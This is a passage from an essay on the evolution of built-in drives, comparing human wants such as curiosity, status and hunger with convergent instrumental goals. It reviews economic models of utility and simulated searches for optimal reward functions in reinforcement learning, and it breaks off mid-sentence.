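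According to Barto and colleagues, a child at play who discovers how to make something interesting happen does it repeatedly, gets better at it, then becomes bored and moves on. The child ends up with skills that may later be useful for purposes nobody had in mind. The psychologist Robert White argued in 1959 that animals need this kind of behaviour to become competent. Curiosity is the most general drive considered here, because almost anything new enough can satisfy it, and what the animal learns can help with many unrelated problems.

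Curiosity is still narrower than a desire for useful information. Most people find their insurance policy dull, although it may matter more to them than anything else they read that week, while the monkeys were curious about a toy train they had no use for.

### Can values be learned?

Tooby and colleagues argue that no animal could learn all its values from its surroundings. A general learner can discover facts because they affect what it senses. For example, an animal can learn by watching that fire burns whatever touches it. But a thing's value is not one of its observable properties. A mother, a predator and a parasite could agree on every fact about a baby, yet the mother would treat it as something to care for, the predator as food, and the parasite as somewhere to live.

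A mind that started with no values could therefore learn a lot about the world and still have no reason to do one thing rather than another. This argument extends David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. Tooby and colleagues conclude that some values must be built in.

Tooby and colleagues argue that humans must have many built-in values. If an animal can't derive its standards for one kind of choice from those it uses for another, it needs separate built-in values for each. For example, flavour and calories are useful standards for choosing food but not for choosing friends, where kindness matters. For the same reason, they think humans need separate motives for sexual attraction, parenting, friendship, avoiding disease, avoiding snakes and predators, and scores of other things.

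The first part of this argument is hard to dispute, but the second is weaker. A single value can give rise to very different standards. An investor who cares only about money judges houses by location and racehorses by speed, and she learned both standards by seeing what made money. Similarly, a baby that began with a few primary rewards, such as sweetness, warmth, touch and relief from pain, might come to value all sorts of people and places through association. Researchers differ widely on how much learning can explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* puts Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett at one end of the spectrum. Connectionism, which explains the mind in terms of networks that learn from experience, is near the other end.

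Tooby and colleagues have a partial answer. An investor can check her bank balance, but an animal cannot sense its fitness, so it cannot use fitness to work out what makes a good mate. This makes a very short list of drives unlikely, but it does not show that there are dozens.

Tooby and colleagues say that the real debate is about how large the built-in core is. They suggest starting with as few built-in values as possible and adding one only when learning can't explain how people behave. By this standard, they see no need yet for a separate motive to walk, because people walk to get to things, and a sense of effort is enough to explain why someone will walk ten feet for a small reward but not ten miles. This example is open to question, since Barto and colleagues report that activity can be rewarding in itself. Toddlers, for example, run in circles without trying to get anywhere.

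The argument also leaves open whether built-in values are narrow. The preferences that Tooby and colleagues take to be built in include one for understanding over confusion and one for mastering a skill over being bad at it. Both could apply to almost any subject.

### Comparison with convergent instrumental goals

If the shared-ends hypothesis is right, human drives should resemble Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals: survival, unchanged final goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Influence over other people is useful for a similar range of ends.

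Curiosity is the human drive closest to a general one, because information improves nearly any plan. But a curious animal looks for what is new to it, rather than for information that bears on its goals, as a planner would. People's interest in handling objects and mastering skills also helps them make better technology, but they lose interest in a skill once it becomes routine, even if it is as useful as ever. Curiosity is still an important exception to the skills-only hypothesis.

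Status and influence partly overlap. People who have status can often get others to do what they want, but it is easy to have one without the other. Someone who secretly controlled a government would have a lot of influence and no admiration for it, and a retired champion may have admiration without influence. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2022) describe social rank as "granted as well as grabbed", meaning that both reputation and intimidation contribute to it.

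Researchers disagree about whether people also have a drive for power. Anderson and colleagues treat the desire for power as varying between individuals, some of whom actively avoid power. They find it puzzling that the desire for status should be more widespread, since power brings many of the same benefits. Ngo thinks evolution did give people a drive towards power itself. If he is right, the human case supports the shared-ends hypothesis more strongly than the evidence on status does.

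Self-preservation in humans takes the form of pain and a number of separate fears. Together these protect people much as a general desire to survive would, at least against dangers that were common in the past. Adults can also fear death itself, and most would say they want to live. It is hard to tell whether this is a further drive or a conclusion people reach because they fear particular ways of dying and want to see their children grow up.

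People do not seem to have a drive to keep their final goals unchanged. Few would be upset to learn that their taste in music will be different in twenty years. A father would probably refuse a pill that stopped him loving his children, but his love for them is enough to explain the refusal.

Resources are the hardest case for the shared-ends hypothesis because they help with almost everything. Money is the most general resource, and Rayo and Robson give it as the clearest example of something people want only as a means. The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham included wealth in his list of simple pleasures, but defended this by pointing to what money can buy. Researchers once thought that brain scans could not distinguish the response to money from the response to sex. Rayo and Robson cite a 2010 study that found subtle differences, which they attribute to money's role as a means. Subtle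 differences in a scan are weak evidence about where a desire came from. Coins are less than three thousand years old and children have to learn what they are for, which is stronger evidence.

Much of what people want from extra money seems to be status, although an older drive to accumulate things in general could still lie behind the desire for money. In studies that Anderson and colleagues review, people often preferred to earn more than others even if that meant earning less in absolute terms, but they cared much less about whether they had more holiday than others. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a raise for a more impressive job title. Among the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Amazon, men who earn more spend a larger share of their income on things that others can see, such as watches and radios.

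## Why selection builds in some ends and leaves others to learning

People enjoy food and sex for their own sake, though in principle they could value them only as means, as most people value money for what it buys. Someone who reasoned well and wanted only descendants would eat to stay alive and look for a mate only to have children. But people often have fewer children than they could in order to have more of other things. Rayo and Robson cite the demographic transition, in which birth rates fell while incomes rose.

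Economists approach this question with a *utility function*, which assigns every outcome a number representing how much an agent wants it. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. If human utility depended only on offspring, people would value everything else only as a means to having offspring. The puzzle is why selection would favour a utility function that also depends directly on things like food and warmth.

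### Too few children to learn from

One difficulty with wanting only offspring is that nobody has enough children to learn which choices lead to more of them. Robson and Robalino (2025) illustrate this in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* with a choice between two options, such as two diets. Diet A leads to two children with probability 2/3 and to one child otherwise. With diet B the probabilities are reversed, so A produces 5/3 children on average and B 4/3. An individual who doesn't know this tries each diet once, then keeps to the one that produced more children, or tosses a coin if they tie.

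A beats B in the trial with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. They also tie with probability 4/9, in which case the individual flips a coin and chooses A half the time. So the individual settles on A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3, and one individual in three ends up with the worse diet.

An individual born with a liking for A never makes this mistake. Those who experiment average 14/9 children after settling on a diet, compared with 15/9 for those who inherit the liking. The difference is small, but after ten generations the second group would have about twice as many descendants. The inherited liking reflects what happened to a large number of ancestors, which is far more evidence than anyone could collect from their own family.

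Children also arrive too late to provide much useful feedback for learning, and *Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* points out that fitness as a whole unfolds over more than a lifetime.

Selection could avoid this problem by fixing behaviour completely, but then the individual couldn't use what it learns about its surroundings. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, studied a compromise using a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers whose payouts the player does not know. Each pull produces some food, and the individual inherits a utility function that matches how much each amount of food adds to its expected number of offspring. It alternates between the levers and tracks how far one is ahead in total utility. Once the lead is large enough, it stays with that lever.

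Given enough pulls, this simple rule does as well as possible whatever the payouts are, and the individual needs no beliefs about probabilities. The individual learns quickly because food comes much more often than children. Robson also proved the converse, that any rule that does this well for every possible set of payouts must lead to the same choices as this utility function.

Some animals are good at problems like this. Robson's *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001) describes a 1978 experiment in which great tits chose between two options with unknown chances of a reward. The birds gave up some immediate reward to find out which option was better, and came within 5% of the theoretical maximum.

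Robson compares utility to the scores that the chess program Deep Blue gave to positions. Chess is too complicated for a program to calculate to the end of the game, so Deep Blue looked a limited number of moves ahead and scored the resulting positions, partly by counting pieces. Pieces matter only because they help a player win, but the program chose its moves by the score. Similarly, an animal that can't foresee how a meal will affect its descendants can still choose by how much it likes the food.

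In 2025, Robson and Robalino gave essentially the same rationale for utility. They compare selection to the owner of a firm who can't observe daily conditions and therefore leaves some decisions to a manager. Selection doesn't plan, but the metaphor describes the division of labour well. Inherited wants carry information about what has been good for fitness over many generations, while the individual works out how to get it in current conditions.

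### Wants that make up for mistaken beliefs

The individual in the diet example has almost no information. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) considers an agent that has some information but interprets it imperfectly.

The agent can accept or reject an option, such as eating some food it has found. If it accepts, it succeeds (survives long enough to reproduce) with probability *p*. If it rejects the option, it succeeds with probability *q*. It estimates both probabilities from noisy signals. Success has a utility of 1, and the act of eating may have a utility of its own, *y*. The agent eats if

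*y* + (its estimate of *p*) > (its estimate of *q*)

If *y* is zero, the agent eats only when it believes eating will help it reproduce. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that this is best if the agent's beliefs are accurate on average in the cases where it considers the two choices equally good. Otherwise selection favours a liking or dislike that makes the agent indifferent where the choices really are equally good on average.

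In one of their examples, *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The true value of *q* is always 1/3, but the agent's impression of it is a random number between 0 and 1, so on average the agent overestimates how well it will do without the food. If it doesn't enjoy eating, it succeeds half the time. With the best value of *y*, which is 1/3, it succeeds about 52.5% of the time. If it knew the true value of *q*, it would succeed about 55.6% of the time, so enjoying food makes up somewhat less than half of the success rate it loses by not knowing *q*.

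The strength of a want therefore doesn't measure how important its object is to fitness. Courtship is essential for many animals, but Samuelson and Swinkels note that someone who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship as well. But the urge to blink becomes irresistible within seconds, presumably because people almost never have a good reason to keep their eyes open for longer. In the abstract of a later version of their paper, Rayo and Robson also reject the common view that people want things in proportion to how much those things contribute to fitness.

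#### Why selection does not simply improve beliefs

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can change what an animal likes much more easily than it can give the animal accurate knowledge. If some people like carrots slightly more than others, and eating carrots makes them healthier, a taste for carrots can spread without anyone knowing why carrots are good. For people to be born with that knowledge, selection would have to build a brain that represents vitamin A, its effects on the body, and how those effects influence reproduction. Even an incomplete summary of what scientists know about nutrition would fill thousands of pages.

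This seems plausible, but it is based on an argument about what selection can easily produce, not on observation. The model also assumes the agent interprets every signal by the same rule, which Samuelson and Swinkels admit is unrealistic. They expect the result to hold in less extreme cases because no brain can have a separate rule for every situation.

#### Famine, snakes and mushrooms

Some beliefs are more reliable than others. Suppose that in the ancestral environment, the movements of game changed every few years, while the risk of famine stayed much the same for thousands of years. A hunter who thought that day's hunt was too dangerous would quite likely be right. But someone who thought food would remain plentiful could easily be wrong, because a famine can follow many good years.

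A strong liking for meat would make people eat when they can, but it would also make them hunt when they shouldn't. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that selection could solve this by making it unpleasant to leave visible food uneaten. People would then find it hard to refuse a steak on the table, where their judgement is poor, but could still decide sensibly whether to go hunting. This could explain why cashews are easier to resist in the pantry than in a bowl on the coffee table.

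Samuelson and Swinkels use a similar argument to explain why many people fear snakes but few fear mushrooms, although both can kill. Suppose one in a thousand crossings of a snake-infested swamp ends in a fatal bite, and nothing happens on the others. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe gets no warning, and has about a 63% chance of dying within a thousand crossings. Now suppose a poisonous mushroom kills two in a thousand people who eat it and makes the rest very ill. Eating it once is twice as dangerous as one crossing, but nearly everyone survives and doesn't eat it again. A built-in fear is therefore more useful for snakes, whose danger people might not discover until it was too late.

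### Combining inherited and local information

Rayo and Robson (2012) put a number on how strong a built-in want should be. Suppose someone has to decide how many kilograms of fat to put on before winter. Call the amount they choose *x* and the best amount σ, which they do not know. Their fitness is

*y* = −(*x* − σ)²

This is highest when *x* equals σ, and large errors reduce it much more than small ones.

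The only information about σ comes from two signals. The first, *s*, represents the experience of earlier generations and can influence the person only through what they inherit. The second, *t*, represents what the person observes this year, such as how much game there is. Each signal equals σ plus a random error that is zero on average. The errors are independent and normally distributed, and their variances (average squared sizes) are *v*ₛ and *v*ₜ. A smaller variance means a more reliable signal.

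A statistician who could see both signals would weight each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The inherited signal would get the weight

λ = (1/*v*ₛ) / (1/*v*ₛ + 1/*v*ₜ)

and the best action would be

*x* = λ*s* + (1 − λ)*t*

The person knows only *t*. If they wanted nothing but offspring, they would choose *x* = *t*, since that is their best guess at σ. Now suppose they also feel a discomfort that grows as *x* moves away from *s*, and let *k* be the strength of this feeling. Given *t*, their expected utility is

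−(*x* − *t*)² − *v*ₜ − *k*(*x* − *s*)²

To find the maximum, set the derivative with respect to *x* to zero:

−2(*x* − *t*) − 2*k*(*x* − *s*) = 0, so *x* = (*t* + *ks*)/(1 + *k*)

This is the statistician's answer if *k*/(1 + *k*) = λ, which means that *k* = λ/(1 − λ). The person therefore makes the best choice if their utility is

*U* = *y* − [λ/(1 − λ)](*x* − *s*)²

They feel uncomfortable when they are much fatter or thinner than *s*, without needing to know that *s* exists, and weigh this feeling against what they believe about the coming winter. The weight λ/(1 − λ) simplifies to *v*ₜ/*v*ₛ, so the feeling should be stronger when their own evidence is less reliable than their ancestors'.

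Suppose ancestral experience favours putting on 10 kg (*s* = 10), while this year's signs point to 15 kg (*t* = 15). The table gives the best choice when the inherited signal is more reliable and when the local signal is. The last two rows give average squared errors over many such decisions.

| | *v*ₛ = 1, *v*ₜ = 4 | *v*ₛ = 4, *v*ₜ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Weight of the built-in term | 4 | 0.25 |
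| Best action *x* | 11 | 14 |
| Average squared error if the person wants only offspring | 4 | 1 |
| Average squared error with the built-in term | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When the inherited signal is more reliable, the built-in feeling keeps the person close to 10 kg and reduces the average squared error from 4 to 0.8. When the local signal is more reliable, the feeling is weak, and the person would have done nearly as well without it. The feeling would have zero weight if the local signal were perfect, and the person could then safely want only offspring. With a perfect inherited signal, the feeling would override everything else, as a rigid instinct does.

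Rayo and Robson also work through a case with two separate decisions, and find that each has its own built-in term with its own weight. They illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall because hikers cross so many. An inherited fear of large animals with fangs and claws is a reliable guide, since people rarely have a good reason to approach one. But hikers often have good reasons to cross a river, and whether it is safe depends on the river. This anecdote isn't evidence, but it shows how one person could have a strong built-in feeling about one danger and rely mostly on judgement about another.

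### Which relations become ends

These models suggest a rule, though they don't prove it. Selection tends to make something an end if it affects fitness in the same way for many generations and an individual would find that effect hard to learn in one lifetime. If the effect varies by place or year and the individual can observe the variation, selection tends to leave it to cognition.

Rayo and Robson's example of choosing a mate meets both conditions for an end. Children benefit if their parents' immune systems are compatible, but nobody is born knowing this or could discover it by trial and error. Mates with compatible immune systems seem to smell good, so people can choose well without knowing about immunity. The location of deer is the opposite case, because it changes constantly and a hunter can go and look. Some stable relations don't become ends because they are easy to learn. Water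 has always been found in low places, for example, but a thirsty animal can learn that quickly.

The rule doesn't directly determine whether ends should be narrow, so it is compatible with the shared-ends hypothesis. Curiosity, for example, could satisfy the rule. Knowing one's surroundings has probably been useful in nearly every generation, but what an animal learns today may not help until years later, with a problem it could not have foreseen. The animal would therefore have trouble learning from experience that exploring is worthwhile, but a built-in liking for novelty could lead it to explore anyway.

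Resources in general have been useful for just as long, but the reason is much easier to see. Someone who has used a sharp knife doesn't need an innate love of knives to want another. Selection would be more likely to add a drive where people underestimate a resource's value, as they might underestimate the value of fat in case of famine. That would favour a desire to eat rather than a desire to own things. On this reading, the models fit the skills-only hypothesis fairly well for resources, and curiosity is an exception one could have expected.

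Such explanations are easy to come up with once we know what people want, and nobody has measured how hard each of these relations was for human ancestors to learn. Simulations can test the rule more directly, because the experimenter controls what the learner can find out.

How hard something is to learn also depends on the learner. An agent that understood the world perfectly would need no built-in end except having offspring, so a more intelligent species should benefit less from other built-in ends. Humans may still have many of these ends because they inherited them from ancestors who understood less.

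### Status as learning from other people's choices

Rayo and Robson sketch how the same model might explain a concern with status. Two people live in the same place and face the same decision, one after the other. The second can't see the first person's local signal, but can see the first person's choice, which partly reveals that signal.

The second person's best choice combines the inherited signal with both local signals. Rayo and Robson show that a second person who is uncomfortable about differing from the first will make this choice. In the winter example with *v*ₛ = 1 and *v*ₜ = 4, the first person puts on 11 kg. If the second person's own observations point to 17 kg, their best choice is 12 kg, which gives 5/6 of the weight to the first person's choice and 1/6 to their own observations.

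Swapping the variances lowers the weight on the neighbour's choice to 5/9. People should therefore copy others more readily where inherited information is reliable, because the neighbour's choice already reflects it. Rayo and Robson think this could be why monkeys learn from each other to fear snakes more readily than they learn to fear flowers.

However, this does not fully explain status. The second person in the example dislikes having more than the neighbour just as much as having less, which is conformity rather than ambition. The model also leaves out respect, which seems to be what people who seek status want. Robson wrote in 2001 that nobody had yet given a definitive account of how a concern with status evolved.

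### Vromen's objections

In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen (2003) objects that Robson's 2001 and 2002 papers offer no evidence that human ancestors faced anything like a two-armed bandit, or that they ever competed with creatures whose behaviour was completely fixed. If such creatures never existed, showing that flexible ones would have beaten them explains little.

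Vromen also doubts that Robson's rule for choosing a lever is as simple as it looks. An animal using it has to remember a running total, perhaps for a long time and while attending to other things. Vromen proposes an easier rule, under which the animal repeats a choice if the last result was satisfying and switches if it was not. But an animal following this rule may keep switching forever, so the utility function guarantees success only for an animal that already has a good memory. Robson himself thinks preferences evolved before sophisticated reasoning. Vromen concludes that the model explains why intelligence is useful to an animal that has preferences, but not how the animal came to have them.

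Rayo and Robson's later model faces a similar objection because the person in it already forms sensible beliefs and weighs them against feelings. The objection matters more for explaining how drives began than for explaining why an intelligent species keeps them.

Vromen's most important objection for the comparison with AI is that Robson considers only two designs, fixed behaviour and flexible reasoning that serves fixed wants. Evolutionary psychologists propose a third, a mind made of modules that can each combine wanting with thinking. For example, people do badly on a certain kind of logic puzzle, but much better if the puzzle is about catching someone who is cheating on an agreement. If minds work like this, specific drives may not be as neatly separable from general cognition as they are in the economic models. The evidence for general abilities in humans suggests that some separation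 exists, but Vromen is right that the models assume it.

Robson and Vromen also disagree about whether utilities save effort. Robson had argued that they do, because a creature choosing among 100 foods would need 4,950 fixed responses, one for each pair, but only 100 utilities. Vromen asks why fixed behaviour would have to work pair by pair, and points out that an animal with utilities has to use time and energy to compare its options for every choice. Rayo and Robson later described their own reason for thinking that humans did not evolve into automata as speculative. Vromen allows that Robson's conclusions may be correct, though he finds the arguments for them poor.

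### Utility in the brain

Vromen also points out that Robson's converse result shows only that successful individuals choose *as if* they had a certain utility function. A creature with completely fixed behaviour could do the same without wanting anything. The result therefore leaves open whether utility is a real quantity in the brain, and Robson and Robalino review newer evidence on that question.

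In a 2014 study by Stauffer, Lak and Schultz, two monkeys chose between gambles and guaranteed amounts of juice, and the researchers used these choices to estimate how much utility each monkey got from each amount. When the monkeys were then given unexpected juice, their dopamine cells fired at rates that closely followed the estimated utilities. This is good evidence that something like utility exists in the brain, though it comes from two animals and one kind of reward. Researchers still disagree about whether dopamine mainly helps animals learn or makes them want things.

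Brain signals are noisy, so an animal can distinguish only a limited number of levels of reward. Robson and Robalino describe a model in which an animal can tell two rewards apart only if one of a fixed number of thresholds lies between them. With one threshold in the best position, it picks the worse of two random rewards 25% of the time, and with nine, 5% of the time. The best positions are where rewards are most common, so the thresholds should move when circumstances change.

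This could help explain why people get used to what they have. Students in Michigan expected people in Los Angeles to be more satisfied with their lives, but students in the two places reported similar satisfaction. Robson and Robalino are more tentative about this application because the link between these brain signals and happiness is less clear. If they are right, what a person wants can stay the same while the amount it takes to satisfy them keeps rising, so even a very specific drive could be hard to satisfy.

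### An accident of history

Built-in wants are one way to pass on what earlier generations experienced, but Rayo and Robson say that humans may have ended up with them by historical accident. In their model, two other designs would produce exactly the same behaviour. A person could be born knowing *s*, want only offspring, and work out the best action. Or they could have a fixed response to every possible value of *t*. In the example where the inherited signal is more reliable, a person with any of the three designs would put on 11 kg. Selection acts on what people do, so it would not favour one design over another.

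Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that selection may have built in wants rather than knowledge because wants are probably easier to build in. But their argument depends on how brains develop and which mutations are likely, and neither model includes these factors.

The designs produce different behaviour when circumstances change. Suppose food becomes plentiful all year, and a doctor shows convincingly that the best amount to put on is now 2 kg. A person who wanted only offspring, and whose inherited knowledge was just a belief about the best amount, would change their mind and put on 2 kg. A person with the built-in feeling might accept everything the doctor said, but the feeling would still have a weight of 4 and favour 10 kg, so they would put on (2 + 4 × 10)/5 = 8.4 kg.

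## What simulated evolution of reward functions produces

In the winter example, Rayo and Robson chose in advance what the built-in feeling would be about and calculated only how strong it should be. A simulation can be used to find both. The experimenter builds a small world and a simple learner, tries thousands of reward functions, and sees which ones produce the most fitness. If the rule suggested by the economic models is right, the best ones should reward things that stay the same from life to life and are hard to learn about.

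### The optimal reward framework

Singh and colleagues define the problem for an agent *A* that has a fixed way of learning but could have any reward function *r* from some set. At the start of its life, chance places the agent in an environment *e*, drawn from a distribution *P*. Its life there produces a history *h*, a record of everything it observed and did. A fitness function *F* turns this history into a single number, such as how many meals the agent ate. The *optimal reward function* is then

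*r*⋆ = arg maxᵣ 𝔼[*F*(*h*)], where *e* ~ *P* and *h* ~ ⟨*A*(*r*), *e*⟩

Here ⟨*A*(*r*), *e*⟩ stands for agent *A* living in environment *e* and learning from reward function *r*. 𝔼 is an average over the environments the agent might be born into and over chance events during its life, and "arg max" picks the *r* that makes this average largest. Because the best *r* depends partly on how the agent learns, two different agents could need different reward functions in the same environment.

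This is an example of *two-level optimization*, in which an outer search shapes an inner learner. The outer search compares reward functions by fitness. The inner learner tries to get reward and has no access to its fitness score. In nature, selection is the outer search and each animal is an inner learner. Singh and colleagues tried a large grid of reward functions and kept the best, but they did not simulate mutation or inheritance.

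The most obvious candidate is a *fitness-based* reward function, which rewards exactly the events that add to fitness and treats all other events alike. The search includes this candidate, so the optimal reward function can't do worse than it does. The experiments test whether another reward function does better and, if so, what else it rewards.

### Thirst

An early experiment in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) used a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four rooms. Food was in one corner and water in another, and their locations varied between lives but not within one. The agent's fitness rose by one for each time step it wasn't hungry, and it became hungry again one step after eating. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and after it drank, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

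The agent used Q-learning, keeping a table of estimates of how much future reward would follow each action in each situation. It usually took the action with the highest estimate, sometimes took a random one, and corrected its estimates as it went. Such an agent could in principle learn that water is worth having even if only food were rewarded.

Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions on agents that lived for 75,000 steps. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one gave a hungry agent less reward when it was thirsty than when it wasn't. The best one gave −0.05 for each step on which the agent was both hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 for each step on which it was only hungry. The size of this difference mattered, because some reward functions rewarded the relief of thirst so much that the agent kept drinking and didn't eat often enough.

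The search therefore produced a narrow drive for something useful only as a means to food. A planner that understood this world would not have needed that drive.

### Opening boxes

In the next experiment, two boxes that could hold food stood in two of the four corners, which gives six possible environments. A closed box always contained food, but the food escaped when the box opened fully, so the agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, while it was half open. An open box closed with probability 0.1 at each step. Each meal added one to fitness. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning a reward to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes.

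When food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps, the best reward function gave a hungry agent a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 for having a box half open. The agent got 0.3 for a meal with one box open and 0.7 with both open. Agents with this reward function ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from each. An open box took ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other box usually took less time, so moving was more productive than waiting. Agents with the best fitness-based reward function mostly waited near one box.

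In a second version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of each agent's 20,000-step life. A fitness-based reward function gives an agent nothing to learn from then, because every step is equally bad. The best reward function gave a hungry agent a penalty of 0.05 on most steps but only 0.01 when a box was half open. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so a smaller penalty works like a small reward. These agents spent the first half of life learning where the boxes were and how to open them, and they ate at nearly their full rate as soon as food appeared, while agents with the fitness-based reward function had to start learning then.

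Singh and colleagues compare the first half of the agent's life to childhood play. The agent was rewarded for opening boxes and would have earned no reward for exploring a new kind of object, though an observer might well think it was curious. A specific drive can look general because the behaviour it produces has no immediate use.

Fitness-based rewards also worked much better with a small penalty for being hungry. The agent initially estimated the value of every action as close to zero, so an action it had tried and been slightly penalized for looked worse than one it hadn't tried. The penalty therefore led the agent to try a wide range of actions early in life, without any reward for novelty.

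From these results, Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp line between doing something for its own sake and doing it for a reward such as food. Eating, like play, only predicts reproductive success, though eating is more closely connected to it. In their view, a primary reward for either evolves because it raises fitness across many environments.

### What rewards store and what learning stores

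In both worlds, the reward function came to encode facts that held in every environment: drinking makes it possible to eat, and food comes from boxes. The agents learned the facts specific to their own environment, such as which corner had the water. The economic models divide information between the reward function and the agent in the same way.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, because Singh and colleagues did not allow the reward functions to depend on the agent's location. The search could not have produced a preference for the north-east corner even if one had been useful. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) removed this restriction in the world with food and water. It used genetic programming, in which the candidates are small computer programs and the search breeds new ones from those that do best. With only hunger and thirst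 as inputs, the evolved reward functions did better than the best one from the grid, since they could take values between the grid points. Adding the agent's coordinates improved fitness only slightly more, as one would expect if location varies too much between lives for an inherited preference to help.

Niekum also gave the search two or four irrelevant inputs, each a random whole number from 0 to 4. These slowed the search relatively little, so an evolutionary process can apparently identify on its own which features of the world matter, at least when there are few features.

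### Curiosity in a bird that cannot see worms

The second main experiment in the 2010 paper produced a general drive. The world was a three-by-three grid arranged as three dead-end corridors, and the agent was a bird looking for a worm. The worm was at the far end of one corridor, and the bird could detect it only by going there. When the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

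This agent was a planner. It counted what had happened after each action in each situation, used these counts as a model of the world, and at every step worked out the best plan according to that model. But it assumed that its current observation contained everything relevant, so its model left out which corridors the agent had already checked.

The reward for an action was a weighted sum of two terms. The first was 1 if the agent had just eaten and 0 otherwise. The second was

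1 − 1/*c*

where *c* is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that situation. If the agent repeats an action immediately, *c* is 1 and the term is zero. If it last took the action ten steps ago, the term is 0.9, and for an action it has neglected for a long time the term is close to 1. The search chose how much weight to give each term, and Singh and colleagues averaged the results over 200 lives.

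| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on neglected actions | Mean worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| None (the agent acts at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

The agent that cared only about worms did far worse than one that cared about nothing. Suppose it wanders until it finds a worm at the end of the top corridor and eats it. Its model now includes worms appearing there, and it has no evidence of worms anywhere else, so it steps away and comes back. Each time it finds no worm, its estimate of the chance of finding one there falls, perhaps to a half, then a third, then a quarter. But the estimate never reaches zero, so the top corridor remains the best place it knows. The model also assumes that an action the agent has never tried does nothing, which leaves the agent no reason to try one. The new worm is in another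 corridor, and no worm can appear in the top corridor until the agent eats it, so the agent can spend the rest of its life returning to an empty corridor.

A random agent didn't get stuck, and it ate a worm about every 165 steps. With the best reward function, the agent ate one about every 24 steps, although its model was just as wrong. Each visit to the top corridor made going there again less rewarding and the neglected corridors more rewarding, so the agent searched them in turn. The reward for a long-neglected action was nearly seven times the reward for eating, but without any reward for eating, the agent would have walked past the worms.

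This drive applies to any action in any place, so in that respect it is as general as human curiosity. It also resembles the boredom a child feels after mastering a new trick.

### Drives that compensate for a limited mind

Curiosity helped this agent because of the particular flaw in its model. A *bounded agent* is one with too little time, information or computing power to find the best policy. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that such agents should often have goals that differ from their designer's, and that the right goals depend on what limits the agent.

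They tested this in the same three corridors. This time the agent could see the worm, but it could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. No agent in this world needs to plan more than eight steps ahead. If an agent that plans three steps ahead is six steps from the worm, none of its possible plans reaches the worm. If it is rewarded only for eating worms, it then picks an action at random. A reward for neglected actions makes it search systematically until the worm comes within range.

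Sorg and colleagues found the best reward function for each planning depth from zero to nine. At depth zero the reward function made no difference, because an agent that doesn't plan can't pursue any reward. At depths of eight or more, an agent rewarded only for worms behaved perfectly, so no added reward could improve on it. The added reward helped at the depths in between, in some cases as much as planning two steps further would have.

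Better information can also make curiosity unnecessary. When Sorg and colleagues made the worm invisible again, they compared the curious bird with an agent that remembered which corridors it had checked since its last meal and used that memory to plan. Over 200,000 steps, the curious bird ate about 65% as many worms as the agent with the better memory. That agent searched the corridors because it tracked where the worm could be, so exploration was an instrumental goal.

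Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent with no limits would gain nothing from goals other than its designer's. Samuelson and Swinkels reached a similar conclusion about perfectly informed people. This supports the skills-only hypothesis in one respect, since it implies that sufficiently good planners don't need general drives. But in the planning experiment, a drive helped agents of middling ability more than weaker or stronger ones, because a drive only helps an agent that can plan well enough to act on it.

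The usefulness of curiosity depends on how good the agent is relative to its problem. Planning eight steps ahead is enough to master three corridors. Humans plan much better than monkeys, but they still can't foresee which things they learn will matter years later, so they are far from the point where curiosity would stop being useful.

A short life, like a lack of foresight, can make an extra reward useful. If an agent in the boxes world lived long enough and the boxes always had food, a reward for meals alone would eventually teach it the best policy. The agents did not live that long, and a reward for opening boxes made them learn faster. Singh and colleagues distinguish such a reward from a *shaping reward*, which leaves the best policy unchanged and loses its influence as the agent learns. The added rewards in these experiments change what the agent is trying to do, and experience does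 not remove them. This is useful if the limitation is permanent, as it was for the bird, but the agent also keeps the drive if its circumstances change and the drive becomes a nuisance.

Different limitations can call for different drives. In another experiment by Sorg and colleagues, the agent's sensors could not tell two squares in a dark room apart, and the added reward depended on how accurate the agent's model was in each place. This suggests that agents could share a goal even if their tasks have little in common. Singh and colleagues point out that the agent's own makeup is among the things that stay the same across environments. If many agents have the same weakness, such as a poor memory for where they have been, the same drive could compensate for it in all of them.

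### Learning a reward function by gradients

Trying every combination works only if the reward function has a few adjustable numbers. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) introduced a way to improve the reward function in small steps during an agent's life. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) described using gradients to train a reward function over many lives. That reward function was a neural network with memory, so the reward for an event could depend on everything that had happened to the agent so far.

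Each life began with a randomly initialized policy and a task drawn from a distribution. The task had its own score, but the agent learned only from the rewards that the network produced. The network's weights, η, changed in the direction that raised the total task score over the agent's life. Zheng and colleagues calculated this direction as

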